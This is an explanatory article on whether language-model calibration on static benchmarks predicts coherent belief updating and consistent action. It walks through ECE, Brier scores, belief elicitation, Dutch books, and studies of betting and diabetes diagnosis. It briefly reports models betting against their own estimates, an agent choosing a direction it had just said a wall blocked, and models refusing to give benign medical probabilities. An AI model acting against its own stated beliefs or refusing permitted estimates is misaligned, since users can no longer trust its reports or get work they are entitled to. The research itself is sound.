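# Whether calibration on a static benchmark predicts consistent belief and action in language models

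## Calibration, belief and consistency: what is being compared

Calibration is the match between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. Researchers measure calibration in large language models by asking a model a fixed set of questions, called a static benchmark, one at a time and comparing its confidence with how often its answers match the answer key. During the test, the model receives no new evidence, has no tools, and faces no objections to its answers. People who use a model usually also want it to change its mind sensibly when evidence comes in and to act in line with its own estimates. Whether a good score on a static benchmark predicts either is an open empirical question.

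*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often bet against their own probability estimates. One of the bets was on a question from the forecasting site Metaculus, whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic will have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Pal and colleagues told the models that the market put the chance at 0.454. At that price, a ticket that pays a dollar if the answer is Yes costs 45.4 cents, and one that pays a dollar if the answer is No costs 54.6 cents. Suppose a model, asked beforehand for its own view, puts the chance of Yes at 0.60 (an invented figure, though the question and the price are real). By that estimate, the Yes ticket is worth 60 cents and the No ticket 40. If the model then buys No, it pays 54.6 cents for a ticket that is worth 40 cents by its own estimate.

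The 0.60 may have been a good forecast. A model could be well calibrated over hundreds of such questions and still place that bet. A buyer or developer would like to know whether well-calibrated models do this less often than badly calibrated ones, which requires comparing models with each other. One can rank a group of models by calibration, then by how faithfully they act on their estimates. If the two rankings agree, the cheap static test can stand in for the expensive test of behaviour. If they are reversed, the best-calibrated model is the one more likely to bet against its own estimates. If they are unrelated, the calibration score doesn't help predict this behaviour, though it may be useful for other purposes. Pal and colleagues got all three results, depending on which behaviour they tested and how they measured belief.

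(Even a perfect agreement between the two orders would leave room for every model in the group to be bad at acting on its estimates. An order says who is better, not who is good.)

*Beyond Forecasting* (2026), which presents an agent for prediction markets, cites recent benchmarks that report a substantial gap between calibrated probability scores and trading results.

### Accuracy, calibration and the scores for them

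Accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right. Confidence does not enter into it.

The usual score for calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the answers into groups ("bins") of similar confidence, commonly ten groups, each ten percentage points wide. Within each group the evaluator takes the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, ignoring its sign, and then averages these differences, with larger groups counting for more:

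ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here N is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in group m, and acc and conf are that group's accuracy and average confidence. The best possible score is zero.

The Brier score does without groups. It is the mean squared difference between each stated probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the thing happened (or the answer was right) and 0 if not:

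Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower score is again better. For example, model A answers ten questions. It assigns 90% confidence to five answers, of which four are right, and 60% confidence to the other five, of which two are right. Its accuracy is 6 out of 10. The gap is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 in the 90% group and 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 in the 60% group. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.15. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and the wrong one adds 0.81, while each right answer at 60% adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 2.25, and dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.225.

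Two more invented models, B and C, show how far these scores can diverge:

| Model | Its ten answers | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | five at 90% (four right), five at 60% (two right) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| B | all at 60%, nine right | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.180 |
| C | all at 50%, five right | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.250 |

Model B is accurate but badly calibrated, because its confidence is far too low. Model C is perfectly calibrated but useless, because its confidence never separates right answers from wrong ones. This ability to separate them is called discrimination, and a model can have some of it even when its confidence is consistently too high or too low. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that every model tested was overconfident when predicting its own success on tasks, yet most distinguished likely successes from likely failures better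 than chance. Model C has the worst Brier score of the models because the score rewards discrimination as well as calibration.

A more accurate language model can be worse calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. It compared each base model, which has only learned to predict text, with its instruction-tuned version, which has been trained further to act as an assistant. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by about 0.13. Putting the questions in the usual chat format added nearly 0.03 more. (This ECE covers the model's confidence in all four options of each question, not just the one it picks.) The base version of Gemma 3 4B got only 49% of the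 questions right, with an ECE of 0.06, while the much larger instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B got 79% right in chat format, with an ECE of 0.11. The Llama model did have the better Brier score, at 0.14 against 0.20.

So we can't say whether calibration predicts consistency without specifying which score we mean. Pal and colleagues measure calibration by ECE. They treat the quality of the answers separately, as "task performance", and measure it by the Brier score for forecasts and diagnoses and by accuracy for benchmark questions.

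ECE is also unstable when there are few answers. If one more of model A's 60% answers had been right, the gap in that group would have vanished and the ECE would have dropped from 0.15 to 0.05. That example has only ten answers, but real forecasting tests can also be small, because a forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known. The questions on which Pal and colleagues had models bet were still open, so they measured calibration on a separate set of 127 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. Split evenly into ten groups, that would be about thirteen questions each.

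### Three ways to read off a belief

All of these scores require a probability, which an evaluator has to extract from the language model. An elicited belief is the probability that a particular extraction method yields. Pal and colleagues used three methods, on the grounds that researchers have not agreed on which is best.

**Token probabilities.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before writing each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. The evaluator asks for a single character, T if the event will happen and F if it won't, and reads the probabilities the model assigned to T and F. The belief is P(T) / (P(T) + P(F)). If the model puts 0.54 on T, 0.36 on F and 0.10 on other tokens, the belief is 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60. For questions with open answers, Pal and colleagues let the model answer first and then asked, in a second turn,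 whether its answer was true or false.

This method takes the least compute, about one token per question, but it works only where the model's provider exposes the probabilities. A one-token answer also gives the model no room to reason. The betting prompt let the model reason before it named a bet, so the comparison was between an immediate answer and a reasoned one. Some of the mismatch may come from that reasoning.

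With forecasts, the probability a model assigns to an answer token can differ from its estimate of how likely the event is. A model that thinks an event is 60% likely, and must reply T or F, can reasonably reply T every time because T is more likely to be correct. Its token probability for T might then be 0.99. If the market price is 0.454, a test of bet direction is unaffected, because 0.60 and 0.99 are both above the price and the model should bet Yes either way. If the price is 0.70, the model should bet No, but an evaluator using 0.99 as the model's belief would wrongly count that bet as a contradiction.

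The second-turn version also has a flaw. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer both as the model's own reply and as something the user had written, and asked each time how likely it was to be correct. Confidence read from the token probabilities was about 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. Pal and colleagues ask about "the answer you have stated", the form that produces higher confidence.

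**Repeated sampling** measures belief by asking the model the same question many times, with its randomness turned up, and counting how often it gives the same answer. Pal and colleagues drew 100 answers per question at temperature 1 (temperature controls randomness) and compared each with the answer at temperature 0, where the model picks the most likely token at every step. A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, judged whether two answers meant the same thing. If 60 of the 100 match, the belief is 0.60.

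Sampling lets the model reason as it normally would and requires no access to its internals. But at 100 answers per question, a benchmark of 1,000 questions takes 100,000 answers per model, and each one must be judged. Pal and colleagues sampled only their three open models because they lacked the resources to sample the four closed ones. The results are also slightly imprecise, as a true share of 0.60 will typically come out anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65. Strictly speaking, sampling measures how stable the answer is, so a model that has learned a popular mistake and repeats it 100 times gets a confidence of 1.00, even if it would express some doubt when asked.

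The evaluator can ask the model to **state a probability**, which neither of the other two methods does directly. Pal and colleagues told the model to end its analysis with a probability between 0 and 1, giving its best estimate even if uncertain, and then to repeat the number alone so that a program could read it. This method takes two turns of conversation, works on any model that can chat, and lets the model reason before answering.

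When Pal and colleagues asked models to state the probability that a patient had diabetes, the models often refused, probably because of safety training, so the researchers used token probabilities for that test. When models do state a probability, it tends to be near the top of the scale. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that all five models it covers mostly stated confidence above 0.90 on 10,000 reasoning problems, although their accuracy differed widely. Stated confidence that varies so little gives little information about what a model knows.

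A model's calibration score depends on how its confidence is measured. On the same exam, in chat format, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B when they read its confidence off the true/false tokens, and 0.41 when they asked it for percentages. They had it rate all four options of each question one by one, so three of every four answers it rated were wrong, which makes good calibration harder for a model that tends to state high confidence. Tian and colleagues (2023), whom they cite, had found that stated confidence was the better calibrated of the two in instruction-tuned models.

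One may also doubt whether any of these numbers is a belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test. If the model acts on the probability it reports, an observer who knows that probability should learn nothing more about what is true from the model's choices. But if, among the cases where it reports 0.60, the model bets Yes more often when the answer is Yes than when it is No, then it has acted on information that its reported probability leaves out. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) instead treats belief as a hidden quantity that is worth assuming only if it helps predict behaviour.

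### Coherence and action consistency

A model's beliefs can conflict with each other or with its actions, and it may have either fault without the other.

A set of beliefs is coherent when a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tests language models' forecasts of stock returns for coherence. The models were asked about the next day's return, measured in standard deviations, in separate conversations. In one especially bad set of replies, the probability of a return between −1 and 0 was 0.4000, between 0 and 1 was 0.3833, and between −1 and 1 was 0.8167. The last figure should have been the sum of the first two, 0.7833. A trader who could deal at these prices in tickets that pay $1 if the return falls within a given range would buy the two narrow ranges for 78.33 cents, sell the wide one for 81.67 cents,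 and keep 3.34 cents no matter what the stock did. Bettors call this a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it, and Andrews and Sarkar use the size of the guaranteed profit to measure incoherence. Across fifteen models, the average profit for each model ranged from about 0.2 to about 20 cents per dollar staked.

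This check needs no answer key, so an evaluator can run it on questions that won't be resolved for years, which is impossible with calibration. But a forecaster can easily be coherent without being accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

Coherent updating extends the idea to changes in belief over time. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of diabetes and then sees a high blood-glucose reading. Bayes' rule determines the new estimate from the first one and from how likely the model thinks such a reading would be with the disease and without it. A model can update coherently by following this rule and still reach a silly diagnosis if its first estimate was silly.

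Action consistency is the degree to which a model's choices are those its own elicited belief recommends. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, give it a precise form:

gap = expected value of the best action under the belief − expected value of the action taken

In the bet on AI revenue, the best action under a belief of 0.60 is to buy Yes, which has an expected profit of 60 − 45.4 = 14.6 cents. Buying No has an expected profit of 40 − 54.6 = −14.6 cents, which is 29.2 cents a ticket worse. That gap doesn't depend on the outcome, so buying No is inconsistent with the belief even if the companies fall short of $100 billion and the No ticket pays out.

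That model was coherent, provided it would also have given No a probability of 0.40. A model has the opposite fault if it gives Yes a probability of 0.60 and then, in a fresh conversation, gives No a probability of 0.60 too, and buys both tickets. Each purchase is consistent with the probability the model stated for that ticket, but together the two probabilities imply an expected profit of 20 cents on a pair of tickets that costs a dollar and always pays a dollar.

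Okcu and colleagues distinguish three reasons an agent may choose badly. It may have the facts wrong, want the wrong outcome, or have suitable beliefs and preferences but pick an action they don't support. They describe three moves in which gpt-oss-20b, a small open model navigating a maze drawn in text, correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and chose that direction anyway. In a betting test, the prompt specifies the model's goal, which is to maximise a stated measure of profit, but it is harder to know whether the model adopts that goal.

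For some actions there is no obvious best choice to measure against. For example, how often a model should back down when a user says it is wrong depends on the user and the task. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* therefore uses a weaker standard. However readily a model backs down in general, on average it should not do so more often on answers it is confident of than on answers it is unsure of. Pal and colleagues apply the same standard to user challenges.

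### The study by Pal and colleagues

Arka Pal and four colleagues released their study on 17 November 2025 and revised it on 4 December. They tested seven instruction-tuned models. Three have open weights, which anyone can download and run: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small. The other four are closed: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since superseded all seven, so the study's figures describe an earlier generation. With so few models to rank, a single outlier can also shift a correlation considerably.

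The original study tested updating, betting and responses to user challenges. To test updating, the researchers took 767 patient records, gave each model some of the measurements from a record, asked about diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. For betting, they used 366 Metaculus questions that opened after 1 January 2025, a date chosen so that the questions could not have been in any model's training data. For user challenges, they told the model that its answer was wrong and noted whether it kept that answer, using four benchmarks that range from grade-school mathematics to graduate-level science.

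A third version of the study, under a new title, keeps the betting and the challenges, drops the diabetes test and adds a test of tool use. For each of 400 trivia questions, the model may either answer or call a search tool. According to the prompt, the tool is reliable and is only for cases where the model is unsure. A consistent model should search more often when its confidence is low. The evidence on updating therefore comes only from the earlier text, which includes the diabetes test, and the evidence on searching comes only from this version.

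## Why good calibration does not guarantee coherent updating or consistent action

A forecaster can have a perfect calibration score and still update incoherently or act against its own forecasts, as simple arithmetic shows.

### Calibrated forecasts that ignore the evidence

Suppose 350 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have diabetes, and a model gives every patient a 0.35 probability of having it. All its forecasts fall into one group, where the average forecast and the share of patients with diabetes are both 0.35, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. Every patient then takes a blood test, which comes back positive for 80% of patients with diabetes and 20% of those without it. The model gives exactly those two figures when asked how reliable the test is. But after seeing each patient's result, it gives everyone 0.35 again, and its ECE is still 0.

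By the model's own figures, a positive result should have moved it a long way:

P(ill | positive) = (0.35 × 0.8) / (0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.2) = 0.28 / 0.41 ≈ 0.68

The same calculation for a negative result gives 0.07 / 0.59, or about 0.12. Of 1,000 patients, 410 test positive, of whom 280 are ill, and 590 test negative, of whom 70 are ill. A model that gave 0.68 to everyone with a positive result and 0.12 to everyone else would also have an ECE of 0. The ECE is therefore the same whether a model uses the test result or ignores it, but the Brier score is 0.150 for the model that uses it and 0.228 for the one that doesn't.

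(The constant forecast is incoherent only because of what the model believes about the test. If it thought the test worthless, giving 0.35 twice would be the right thing to do.)

Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), mentions a weather forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, similarly point out that a language model has a calibration error of exactly zero if it always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence.

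Checking calibration separately for each test result would expose the constant forecaster's error. Among the patients who tested positive, it gives a probability of 0.35, but 68% are ill, a gap of 0.33. Calibration depends on the population as well as the forecaster, so a forecaster can be calibrated on a whole population and badly off on part of it. Matta and colleagues illustrate this with the questions that a model gets wrong, but that test is unfair because any confidence above zero fails on those questions, even the best possible forecaster's. Splitting the patients by test result is fair because the model has the result when it makes its forecast. Dawid likewise allows an evaluator to select cases by anything the forecaster could have known in advance, but not by the outcome.

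*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) proves that any updating rule that is calibrated whatever the true distribution is must sort the possible observations into groups and apply Bayes' rule to the group containing the actual observation. The constant forecaster puts positive and negative results into the same group, so it learns only that the patient took a test. In the 2014 version, a calibrated rule whose predictions are as precise as calibration allows must also be a form of conditioning on the evidence, so calibration and precision together do lead towards Bayes' rule. Calibration on a benchmark is much weaker than either condition because it covers only one population.

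A calibrated model can also contradict itself on every question without any new evidence. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives an example in which an event happens half the time. The model gives a probability of 1 or 0 when asked whether the event will happen, and is always right, but it always gives 0.5 when asked whether the event will *not* happen. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, but the two probabilities add up to 1.5 or 0.5 each time, which leaves the model open to a Dutch book on every question. Kato proves that calibrated answers to related questions need to fit together only on average, as they do here, where the sums average 1.

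### Coherent forecasts that are wrong

A model can also update coherently but be poorly calibrated. Suppose a second model applies Bayes' rule exactly, using the blood test's true error rates, but starts with a 0.90 probability of illness for every patient. A positive result raises that probability to 0.97, and a negative result lowers it to 0.69. Both updates are correct given the starting probability, but only 12% of the patients with a negative result are ill, and the model's ECE after the test is 0.46.

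The statistician Joseph Kadane gave a purer example in a comment printed with Dawid's article. Someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent.

A theorem in Dawid's article seems to tie coherence to calibration. Every day, a forecaster gives the probability of rain for the next day, and learns each outcome before making the next forecast. An evaluator picks out some of the days, for instance all those on which the forecast was close to 30%. Let p be the share of those days on which it rained and π the average forecast for them. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, meaning that the forecaster must assign probability 1 to the difference p − π shrinking to zero as the selected days accumulate.

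The proof uses the definition of a coherent forecast, in which the forecaster's probability for tomorrow is the expected value of the outcome given everything the forecaster knows today. The forecaster therefore assigns each forecast's error (the outcome minus the probability) an expected value of zero, whatever the earlier errors were. The errors add up like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. If the stakes are limited, the average winnings per round tend to zero, so the forecaster expects the average error, p − π, to do the same.

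That certainty is not evidence of calibration, because the forecaster assigns the probability of 1 and the proof does not depend on the actual weather. Kadane's forecaster is equally certain of being calibrated until the first dry odd-numbered day. If a language model were coherent, its certainty of being calibrated would not be evidence of calibration either.

Dawid's theorem led him to the uncomfortable conclusion that a coherent forecaster has to dismiss all evidence of miscalibration, however strong, and that a forecaster who adjusts later forecasts to correct for a bad record is no longer coherent. He thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some coherent forecaster could take its own record into account and so never be miscalibrated. Oakes (1985) proved that no such forecaster exists. Kadane was less troubled because, in his view, a coherent forecaster has already decided how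 to respond to every possible run of outcomes, and no finite run settles what happens in the limit.

Coherence can produce real calibration when the forecaster sees outcomes and starts with a prior that does not rule out the truth. Dawid's example is a forecaster who initially treats every possible rate as equally likely. After n cases with r occurrences, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (r + 1) / (n + 2) that the next case will be an occurrence. In the clinic, without the blood test, such a model would give the 1,001st patient a probability of 351 / 1,002, or 0.350. A model certain from the start that the rate is 0.90 would still give 0.90.

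A language model gets no feedback on outcomes while it takes a static benchmark, and without feedback, even a coherent forecaster may not expect to be well calibrated. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) studied forecasters who treat a set of events as interchangeable and get no feedback. Such a forecaster expects to be well calibrated only if they also regard the events as independent. Suppose a model is judging 100 claims from one source, and thinks it equally likely that the source is right about everything or wrong about everything. The coherent probability for each claim is 0.5, but the fraction of true claims will be either 0 or 1, so the model should expect an ECE of 0.5. It would look badly calibrated on this set even though it had reasoned correctly.

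### What calibration is worth to a decision-maker

Calibration does have a use in decisions. Suppose the clinic has to decide whom to treat. Treating a well patient does 1 unit of harm, leaving an ill patient untreated does 3, and the other two combinations do none. If the forecasts are calibrated, then among all the patients with forecast p, a share p is ill. Treating that group does (1 − p) units of harm per patient on average, and leaving it alone does 3p. Treatment is better when

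1 − p < 3p, that is, when p > 0.25.

Someone who has only the forecasts can't tell apart two patients with the same forecast, so they can only choose what to do at each value of p. The threshold rule takes the less harmful option at every value, so no other rule that uses only the forecasts can do less harm in total.

The guarantee weakens gradually as calibration gets worse. Suppose the true share of ill patients in a group with forecast p is q. The rule makes the wrong choice only if p and q lie on opposite sides of 0.25, and the extra harm is then |1 − 4q| per patient, which is at most 4 × |p − q|. Averaged over all patients, the extra harm compared with the best rule is at most four times the ECE, provided the ECE treats each distinct forecast as its own group. The ECE usually uses wider groups, in which errors in opposite directions can cancel, so the bound may fail.

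Applied to the clinic, this gives the following results per 1,000 patients:

| Forecasts after the test | ECE | Who gets treatment | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 for everyone | 0 | everyone, as the threshold requires | 650 |
| 0.68 if positive, 0.12 if negative | 0 | positives, as the threshold requires | 340 |
| 0.68 if positive, 0.12 if negative | 0 | negatives, against the threshold | 1,360 |
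| 0.97 if positive, 0.69 if negative | 0.46 | everyone, as the threshold requires | 650 |

The model that treats the wrong patients makes calibrated forecasts that follow Bayes' rule and contain all the information in the test. It still does twice as much harm as a clinic that treats everybody, because the guarantee holds only if someone applies the decision rule, and this model does not. Its expected calibration error (ECE) remains 0 because the calculation does not include treatments.

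The guarantee also covers only policies based on the forecasts alone. Treating everyone is the best such policy for a constant forecast of 0.35, but it does 650 units of harm, nearly twice the 340 that result from acting on the test result. A model can therefore do less harm by acting inconsistently. Suppose a model states 0.35 for every patient but treats only those who test positive. Since 0.35 is above the treatment threshold, its stated belief implies that it should treat the other 590 patients too. Leaving them untreated is inconsistent with that belief, but it reduces harm because the model's choices reflect the test result and its stated probabilities do not.

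The literature on calibrated decisions assumes that someone acts on the forecasts. In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (1997), Foster and Vohra studied players who repeatedly play a game and forecast each other's moves. If the forecasts are calibrated and every player makes the best reply to them, play settles into a correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which no player gains by deviating from their assigned move. The theorem assumes that players make the best reply, which calibration doesn't guarantee. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021), Zhao and colleagues propose a less demanding standard, "decision calibration", which requires forecasts to be reliable only for the choices that a given class of users might face. This is much easier to achieve when there are many possible outcomes, but those users also benefit by choosing the best action given the forecast.

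In some systems, a program applies the rule by comparing the model's probability with 0.25 to decide whether to order the treatment, so the condition holds by design. An AI agent usually makes the choice itself. It may give a probability in one reply and name an action in another, and training it only to state calibrated probabilities doesn't reward it for acting on them. Some agents may act on them anyway, but one has to test whether they do.

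### Testing models' confidence against the laws of probability

These examples show what is possible, but not how language models actually behave. In 2026, two groups tested whether the confidence estimates that researchers extract from models obey the laws of probability.

In the main experiments of CoherenceBench, a set of tests by Matta and colleagues, the researchers measured the confidence of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model using stated probability, token probability and repeated sampling (16 answers per question). One test uses two-step questions from a dataset called MuSiQue. An invented example is "Which river runs through the city where this author was born?" The researchers also asked the second step alone, with the city filled in. Anyone who can answer the whole question can answer that step, so confidence in the step should never be lower than confidence in the whole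 question. Sampled confidence was lower for the step on 31% of questions. Another test multiplies the confidence in the two steps, which should give the confidence in the whole question. The product differed from the model's measured confidence in the whole question by 0.257 on average.

The other two readings violated the rule about easier questions far less often, at 4.9%, but this was not evidence of coherence, because they were nearly always close to 1 and 1 × 1 = 1. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the model often gave several different answers to the same question and rated each of them almost certain. Those ratings should have added up to 1, but the totals differed from 1 by an average of 5.06 for stated confidence and 4.13 for token probabilities.

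Some of the 31% may be noise. A share based on 16 answers can easily be off by 0.1, which is enough to put two close confidences in the wrong order. Matta and colleagues reply that violations grew as they drew more samples, but they checked this on rewordings of a question, not on the two-step questions. They also acknowledge that a violation may mean the sampled share is a poor measure of what the model believes.

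More seriously, none of the three readings was well calibrated. Matta and colleagues measured a root-mean-square version of the ECE on SimpleQA and got 0.251 for sampling and 0.700 and 0.778 for the others. Their abstract describes estimators that break the laws of probability "despite appearing well-calibrated", but these estimators were poorly calibrated too. The abstract also claims that interventions can lower calibration error without reducing the violations, which is only partly true. Telling Llama 3 8B to think step by step lowered its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212, but it also lowered the error on the multiplication test from 0.244 to 0.144. The model's sensitivity to rewording hardly changed. Of two 70-billion-parameter models, the one with further training on human preferences was slightly better calibrated but did 15% worse on the multiplication test.

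Matta and colleagues also ran smaller versions of the tests on nine other models, five of which have scores for calibration and for both two-step tests. Of the five, Llama 3 8B had the best calibration and the smallest error on the multiplication test, but also the highest rate of violations on easier questions, at 40%. With standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points on the violation rates, five models can't establish a pattern, but they show that whether good calibration goes with coherence can depend on which law of probability one tests.

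*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) comes closer to the case that CoherenceBench lacks. It reports that confidence measures with good calibration or discrimination often give different values when the prompt is reworded, or the same value when the answer's meaning changes. There is also some evidence that coherence needs its own training. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta and colleagues penalised a model during training for probabilities that would let a bettor make a sure profit, which improved coherence more than training on the Brier score did.

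The other test concerns Jev, a TypeSafe product whose selling point is calibration. Jev is a typed-decision model, which takes a description of a case and a question and returns a probability that a program can act on, instead of text. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave it 160 cases, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. In 100 cases, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it had to judge what a biomedical study had found. For each label, they asked in separate requests whether it applied and whether it did *not* apply. That gave 480 pairs of probabilities, each of which should sum to 1. They put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, and read its probabilities in two ways.

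| System | Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | Pairs with both answers on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 32 of 480 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | 0.122 | 57 of 480 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probability | 0.293 | 200 of 480 |

In 196 of those 200 pairs, Qwen's token probabilities favored "no" on both questions, so a program with a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected both a statement and its negation about the same case. Jev did much better, and it stayed ahead when Li and colleagues compared only pairs on which the two systems gave the label similar probabilities. But its error was still about five times the 0.013 expected from random variation between identical requests. The contradictions were concentrated where Jev was unsure, which is also where a small shift in probability is most likely to change a decision. Li and colleagues didn't test rewordings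 that keep the logic the same, so part of the error may come from sensitivity to wording. The probabilities for two descriptions of the same pair of labels, "not X" and "either Y or Z", differed by 0.060.

Li and colleagues found a calibration error in Jev without using an answer key. When Jev gave probabilities to the three labels one at a time, they added up to 1.14 on average. Exactly one label applies in each case, so the statement "the label is X" is true one time in three, but Jev gave such statements an average probability of 0.380. A calibration test on those questions would have detected the excess, but a test that asked Jev to choose among the three labels would not have, because the probabilities it gives for that kind of question always add up to 1.

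Kato turned this observation into a method that uses contradictions to calculate a lower bound on a model's calibration error. In a study with four systems, including Jev, and two datasets, seven of the eight combinations passed a pilot test, and all seven had lower bounds above zero, from 0.029 to 0.194. A bound of zero would not have shown that a system was well calibrated, because a model can be wrong without contradicting itself. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, by which the chance of an event must equal its average chance across the possible circumstances, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. The least coherent model was about 4.5 times worse than the most coherent, and a model's probabilities also tended to be wrong on the items where it kept breaking the law.

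## Testing whether a model updates its beliefs coherently

To test updating, a researcher asks a model for a probability, supplies new evidence, asks again, and compares the change with the one Bayes' rule requires. The required change is hard to work out because it depends on the model's own estimate of how strong the evidence is.

### The diabetes test

Pal and colleagues used 767 records from the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset, which gives each patient's diagnosis alongside measurements such as age, weight, number of pregnancies and blood glucose. For each record, they took these steps:

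1. They split the measurements at random into two parts, X and E.
2. They showed the model X, asked whether the patient would be classified as diabetic, and read a probability off the tokens T and F. This is the prior, p₁.
3. In a second turn of the same conversation, they revealed E and asked again. This gave the posterior, p₂.
4. They elicited two likelihoods from the model: how probable the measurements in E would be if the patient had diabetes, and how probable if not, given X in both cases.
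5. They calculated the posterior that the model should have reached by its own figures, p₂*.

The last step uses Bayes' rule:

p₂* = P(E | ill, X) × p₁ / [P(E | ill, X) × p₁ + P(E | well, X) × (1 − p₁)]

Suppose a model sees one pregnancy and a glucose reading of 106 and gives a prior of 0.35 (all the probabilities in this example are invented). It then puts the likelihood of the remaining measurements at 0.6 if the patient is ill and 0.2 if the patient is well. The required posterior is

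(0.6 × 0.35) / (0.6 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.65) = 0.21 / 0.34 ≈ 0.62

If the model answers 0.90 instead, it has overshot by 0.28. The error is clearer in odds. By the model's own likelihoods, the evidence should triple the odds of illness, but an answer of 0.90 multiplies them by nearly 17.

Pal and colleagues scored each model by the mean squared difference between p₂ and p₂*. They call this a Brier score, although it compares two probabilities rather than a probability and an outcome. The squared difference in the example above is 0.08. Llama 3.1 8B was the most coherent, with a score of 0.06. The other six models scored between 0.11 and 0.25, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the worst.

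The study gives two seemingly conflicting figures for the size of these errors. Its abstract reports an average difference of up to 30%, while its main text reports a mismatch of about 50% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 50% is the square root of 0.25, so it is a root-mean-square gap, which weights large errors more heavily than a plain average does. Pal and colleagues don't explain the 30%, but it is probably the mean absolute gap. The two figures are compatible, since a model that was off by 0.83 on 36% of patients and exactly right on the rest would have a mean absolute gap of 0.30 and a root-mean-square gap of 0.50.

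On this reading, most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's error came from patients for whom the two posteriors were near opposite ends of the scale, rather than from moderate errors on every patient. No gap between two probabilities can exceed 1, so a mean squared gap of 0.25 implies a mean absolute gap of at least 0.25. The mean absolute gap can be as low as 0.30 only if most of the total comes from patients with gaps near 1.

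The study also compared the probabilities with the actual diagnoses. For every model except GPT-4o, the posterior predicted the diagnosis worse than the prior did, even though the model had more information by then. A coherent forecaster expects new evidence to improve its Brier score, or at worst to leave it unchanged.

### Weak points of the diabetes test

The one-token answers could have caused some of this decline. Suppose that, after the first measurements, a model estimates a 0.50 probability that a patient is ill and splits its token probability evenly between T and F. Its expected Brier score is 0.25. The remaining measurements raise its estimate to 0.70, and 70% of such patients are ill. Reporting 0.70 would improve its expected score to 0.21. But T is now more likely to be correct, so, as with the forecasts, the model may give T a token probability of 0.99, which would worsen its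 expected score to 0.29. The test would also show a gap of 0.29 from Bayes' rule, although the underlying estimate had followed the rule exactly.

Stated probabilities might have avoided this problem, but the models often refused to give them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* finds that stated probabilities are fairly good measures of belief, especially in highly capable models, so a medical test that got around the refusals would be worth running.

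The likelihoods are a bigger concern. Pal and colleagues don't print the prompt they used to elicit them, and the question is strange. The probability that a patient has one exact combination of age, weight and blood pressure is tiny, whether the patient is diabetic or healthy. Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of these two probabilities, and small errors in tiny numbers can change their ratio greatly. With a prior of 0.35 and likelihoods of 0.002 if ill and 0.001 if well, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 0.52. If the model swaps the two likelihoods, the posterior becomes 0.21.

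For the same six models, the calculated posterior p₂* predicted the diagnosis better than the elicited posterior p₂. This doesn't show that the likelihoods are informative, because the prior also predicted better than p₂, and p₂* would equal the prior if a model always gave the same likelihood for ill and well patients.

The test also covers only one disease and one dataset, so it can't show whether the strong correlation it found between coherent updating and good calibration (0.96) holds elsewhere. The dataset is public, so the models may have seen the records during training, whereas Pal and colleagues chose their betting questions to rule this out.

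### Larger models and the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

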